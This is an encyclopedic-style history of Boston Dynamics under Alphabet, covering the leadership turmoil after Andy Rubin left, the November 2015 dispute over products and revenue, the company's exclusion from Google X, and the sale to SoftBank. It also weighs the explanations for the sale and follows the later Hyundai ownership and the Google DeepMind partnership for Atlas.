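By 2024 Raibert thought that the media and YouTube commenters exaggerated the fear. When he takes Spot to his talks, he says, people crowd round to pose for selfies with it, pet it and put clothes on it. He adds that "maybe it's self-selecting", and people who come to hear a roboticist probably do like robots already. His engineers also made Spot small so that it would not intimidate people, so its popularity is weak evidence of how the same crowd would feel about a 180-pound humanoid. But YouTube commenters are self-selected too, and Hohne's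 "negative threads" are no better a measure of how most people felt after watching the video, which had 15 million views.

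## The dispute over products and money, and the sale to SoftBank

Boston Dynamics and its managers at Google had been arguing about products and income for months before the Atlas video came out. Andy Rubin, who led the purchase, had requested ten years to build a robotics business, but his successors wanted income much sooner.

### A robotics group without a leader

Rubin left in October 2014. *Google Paid Android Inventor Andy Rubin $90 Million to Keep Quiet* (Fleishman, 2018) relays a later *New York Times* report that Google paid him $90 million to resign after finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. His spokesperson denied the substance of this account.

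In a farewell email, Rubin told his staff that they would launch "a suite of 1.0 products" before 2020, according to Business Insider India's *Google's robot group struggles to fill leadership vacuum* (2015). He later told the outlet that he had left once the team and strategy were in place. He said he had personally pitched the plan to every company he bought, and that "they saw me as their sponsor". Unnamed sources said his exit particularly surprised Marc Raibert, who declined to comment.

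James Kuffner, who had managed Replicant's research, took over. He was an expert on humanoid robots but had little experience developing products. In 2015 Jonathan Rosenberg, a long-serving Google manager and adviser to Larry Page, replaced him. Rosenberg filled in while Alphabet talked to candidates for a permanent chief executive, but the search failed. Alphabet did hire Hans Peter Brøndmo, who had last worked at Nokia, to help with management, but by then it was folding the group into Google X, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Alphabet Shakes Up Its Robotics Division* (2016) reports.

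Replicant would have been hard for anyone to run because it had roughly ten companies in several countries, working on unrelated projects. One former Google executive told Business Insider India, "I would never want that job." Alphabet was also pressing each of its businesses for a reasonable plan to bring in revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google gives up on robots, looks to sell Boston Dynamics* (2016).

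### The meeting of 11 November 2015

The leaked minutes come from a Replicant meeting that Vision Systems Design dates to 11 November. Rosenberg said there that a start-up of Replicant's size could not spend "30-plus percent of our resources on things that take ten years". He wanted enough revenue to cover expenses within "a few years".

Rosenberg objected to how much of the work was long-term, but did not say that all of it had to stop. The quoted passages do not show whether Boston Dynamics alone accounted for the 30 per cent. Rosenberg's timetable was closer to Rubin's than it looks, since Rubin had promised the first products before 2020. The bigger change was that Rosenberg expected the robots to pay for themselves by about then, while Rubin had promised only to launch them.

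Raibert replied that the work in Boston was the only way to get to a product. The Christian Science Monitor quotes him as adding that he and his colleagues were not "the pie-in-the-sky guys as much as everyone thinks we are". So he accepted that there should be a product but thought better walking machines had to come first.

Aaron Edsinger, Google's director of robotics in San Francisco, had a different complaint. He had been trying to develop a low-cost electric four-legged robot with Boston Dynamics, but had met "a bit of a brick wall around the division", according to Tobe. This is one manager's account, and no reply from Raibert has been published. Boston Dynamics had no objection to electric four-legged robots, since Marines had tried out its battery-powered Spot two months earlier. The disagreement may have been over the robot's price or who would control the project.

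Later events supported both Raibert and Rosenberg. Raibert was right about how to get to a product, since Boston Dynamics' first commercial robot, the electric Spot, came out of the Boston work. The company began leasing Spot in 2019 and selling it in 2020 for $74,500, though it was not the low-cost machine Edsinger had wanted. But five years after the meeting, the company was still a long way from covering its expenses. By December 2020 it had sold about 400 Spots, worth some $30 million, while its operations had cost its next owner, SoftBank, more than $150 million, according to TechTalks' *The fate of Boston Dynamics* (2020).

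### Why Boston Dynamics stayed out of Google X

In December 2015 Alphabet dissolved Replicant and moved its staff into Google X, but Boston Dynamics did not go with them. Astro Teller, who ran X, explained why in an interview for Fox Business' *Alphabet Is Ending Its Robotics Program*. He called the people at Boston Dynamics some of the most talented roboticists in the world, but said, "The ethos they have and the ethos we have weren't super-compatible", and that anyone who joined X had "to sign up for our way of doing things".

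Teller chose a problem first and then looked for technology that might solve it. He told the former Replicant staff to do the same, and said that an identity built on robots was as meaningless as one built on owning Apple computers. Boston Dynamics had done the reverse, spending more than twenty years improving legged machines and looking for customers. The reporter, Jack Nicas, also understood Teller to suggest that the company had stayed out because it would not give up its humanoids.

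Several accounts nevertheless place Boston Dynamics inside X. TechRadar's *Google is selling the company that builds those freaky cheetah robots* states that it joined X when Google reorganised itself as Alphabet, and some reference pages name X as its owner from 2013. The 2013 date can't be right, because Google ran its robotics companies as a separate group until late 2015. TechRadar's version probably comes from reports like a January 2016 *New York Times* article, which described the group's move into X and, in the passages RoboticsTomorrow reprinted, made no exception for Boston Dynamics.

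Teller is the better authority because he spoke on the record and decided who joined X. *Inside Robotics at X* (Brøndmo, 2017) is consistent with his account, since it says that X took in "a number of robotics start-up teams" in late 2015, which need not mean all of them. Boston Dynamics therefore belonged to Alphabet until the sale but was never part of X.

### What the company cost

The Pentagon had paid Boston Dynamics nearly $140 million in military contracts over about 14 years, or roughly $10 million a year. Under Google, the company reportedly cost around $50 million a year to run, five times as much.

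The $50 million figure is unconfirmed. *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* (Bartneck, 2022) is a podcast whose co-host gives the figure with the word "reportedly" and names no source. The podcast is also inconsistent about other figures, giving three different prices for the sale to SoftBank. The amount is at least plausible, because TechTalks reports that Boston Dynamics tripled its staff under SoftBank and cost SoftBank $150 million, a third of which is $50 million. But the comparison holds only if the $150 million covered a single year, which the article does not specify.

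Even if the figure is right, the comparison overstates the gap. Most of the contract money came in the three years before the purchase, including $31.2 million in 2013, so a better estimate of the gap when Google bought the company is about $19 million a year. The contract total also leaves out income from other customers, such as Sony.

The comparison cannot show how much money Google lost by not seeking new military work. Google may have spent some of the $50 million on growth that a company dependent on research contracts would never have attempted. It is also uncertain how much Pentagon income would have continued, because the Robotics Challenge was ending and the Marines did not want LS3. Even if the Pentagon had kept paying at the 2013 rate, it would have covered only about three fifths of the reported cost, leaving a shortfall that Rosenberg could still have objected to.

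### Why Alphabet sold

When news of the planned sale came out in March 2016, Teller would not confirm that Boston Dynamics was for sale, so even he gave no reason on the record for Alphabet's decision. People have offered five main explanations, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Explanation | Documents and named people | Anonymous sources and inference |
|---|---|---|
| No product soon | Rosenberg and Raibert in the minutes | Two people familiar with Alphabet's plans |
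| Poor cooperation | Edsinger in the minutes, Teller in his interview | A person familiar with the robotics group |
| Lost leadership | Rubin on how his exit affected the companies | Current and former staff |
| Public image | Hohne's emails | Reporters' inference that her worry influenced the sale |
| Lost military income | Federal spending records, which show the fall but no link to the sale | Commentators' inference |

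The best-supported explanation for the sale is the lack of a product. Bloomberg's two sources said that Alphabet did not expect a marketable product in the next few years. The Christian Science Monitor attributed this claim to Google and shortened the period to two years, but Google had declined to comment.

Outside experts thought this forecast was reasonable. Jerry Pratt's IHMC team had come second in the Robotics Challenge with an Atlas. In the autumn of 2015, before anyone outside knew of a sale, he said he could not think of a minimum viable product for a humanoid, meaning a simple first version that customers would pay for. An early computer could be bad and still save its owner money, he said, but "a really crummy humanoid robot's going to lose you a lot of money", because it has to compete with workers on the minimum wage. Xconomy's *Google and Boston Dynamics* published his remarks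 after the news broke. Axios' *Why did Alphabet sell the coolest robotmaker on the planet?* reported that Martial Hebert, who directed the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, admired the robots' "fantastic locomotion" but thought that turning it into a commercial product would be a big achievement.

Alphabet kept the other teams even though they had no products either, so the lack of a product does not explain why it treated Boston Dynamics differently. According to Robohub's *Stifled ambitions* (2017), *Bloomberg Businessweek* found that year that none of the robotics companies Google had bought had robots in use outside Alphabet's own offices. But the teams that went into X had agreed to look for new uses for their work.

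According to the anonymous sources in Fox Business, Alphabet executives asked Boston Dynamics to concentrate on something that could make money within a few years, its executives resisted, and Alphabet then decided to sell. Only these sources report the final step, but the rest fits the minutes and what Teller said on the record. This explanation, which also draws on the complaints about cooperation, is the most convincing of the five because it accounts for why Alphabet chose to sell this company. Schaft, which Alphabet sold at the same time, also made walking robots and, according to Robohub, operated separately from the other robotics companies.

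Rubin's exit is better seen as a background cause. It left every company in the group without its sponsor, so it cannot explain why Alphabet sold Boston Dynamics in particular. But it did remove the executive who had promised Raibert time. Colin Angle, the chief executive of iRobot, told Fox Business that Rubin had left a set of academically minded companies "without a clear mission" and that they needed someone of his standing to turn them into a business. The evidence that public image was a cause is weaker, because Hohne wrote her emails months after the dispute over money had begun.

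Angle also made the best case that losing military income mattered. He argued that walking is mainly useful in places like jungles and mountainsides, which interest the military and few other customers, so Boston Dynamics was a poor fit for an owner that did not want to sell to the military. The article adds that Google had said it would not sell the robots for military purposes, a stronger promise than the one reported in 2013. It also wrongly states that Google had pulled the company's robots out of the Pentagon's contest the year before, when in fact Atlas robots competed in the finals.

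Angle's argument has some merit. Google had decided not to pursue the one customer that had paid well for legged robots, and then asked Boston Dynamics to cover its costs. But none of the quoted minutes mention Pentagon money, and the Marines had turned down both LS3 and Spot for practical reasons. Demaitre lists the loss of LS3 among the company's troubles without claiming that it led to the sale. Angle also underestimated the civilian market, since Spot's later buyers included power utilities, builders and mining companies. Losing military income probably made Boston Dynamics more expensive to keep, but this does not appear as a reason for selling in any document or any named insider's account.

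### Toyota, Amazon and SoftBank

In March 2016, Bloomberg's sources named the Toyota Research Institute and Amazon as possible buyers. Toyota declined to comment and Amazon did not respond. Both were plausible buyers. Amazon already made warehouse robots, and Gill Pratt, who had run the Robotics Challenge, headed the Toyota institute. Kuffner had also joined Toyota that January. Gregory Huang of Xconomy thought Toyota was the likely buyer, and suggested Raytheon and the owner of Universal Robots as other candidates. It is unclear whether any of these companies made an offer.

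Alphabet took more than a year to find a buyer. SoftBank announced on 9 June 2017, Tokyo time, that it would buy Boston Dynamics and Schaft. Kageyama (2017) reported in *SoftBank buys robotics leader Boston Dynamics from Alphabet* that the companies did not disclose the price or when the deal might close. The podcast's three figures for the price range from $165 million to $188 million. The price Google had paid is just as uncertain. Business Insider India cited an estimate of $50 million to $90 million for eight of Rubin's purchases together, which would make the $500 million guess for Boston Dynamics alone far too high. Without reliable figures for either deal, outsiders cannot tell whether Alphabet made or lost money on the resale.

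SoftBank already sold Pepper, a talking, wheeled companion robot that could not lift anything heavy. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, called Raibert's team "the clear technology leaders in advanced dynamic robots". An Alphabet spokesperson said that robotics had "great potential" and that the company was happy to see Boston Dynamics and Schaft join SoftBank. Alphabet said it was still committed to robotics, including research on robots that learn from experience. Raibert said he was excited by "SoftBank's bold vision" (Fox Business, *SoftBank Buys Robotics Firms Boston Dynamics, Schaft From Alphabet*, 2017).

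None of these statements mention military work. But in a report carried by Fortune as *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017), Reuters expected Boston Dynamics' military projects to lead to a review by the US government committee that checks foreign purchases for security risks. In the same report, Arnis Mangolds, a robotics expert who had worked with the company, said its technology was "not ready for prime time, and very few people have a tolerance for that".

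### Hyundai and the return of Google's software

SoftBank controlled Boston Dynamics for about four years. On 21 June 2021 the South Korean carmaker Hyundai completed its purchase of an 80 per cent stake, which valued the company at $1.1 billion, according to SoftBank (2021). SoftBank's remaining 20 per cent shrank to 9.65 per cent as Hyundai put in more money. In July 2026 SoftBank exercised its right to sell Hyundai the rest, as Nam (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*. Hyundai was still reviewing the purchase, which would give it full ownership.

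Boston Dynamics did not announce plans for a commercial humanoid until 2024. It decided to build one after advances in AI had made robots quicker to train, according to its 5 January 2026 announcement of a partnership with Alphabet's Google DeepMind (Boston Dynamics, 2026). The companies agreed to put DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models on the new Atlas and to do joint research at both companies, starting with tasks in car factories. The models are meant to let robots of any shape perceive their surroundings, reason and use tools. DeepMind had hired Aaron Saunders, Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer, in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas*.

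Under the new arrangement, Alphabet supplies AI for the Atlas robot, while Hyundai pays for the hardware and provides the first factory where Atlas will work. Hyundai plans to have Atlas sort parts at its American plant in 2028 and assemble them from 2030.
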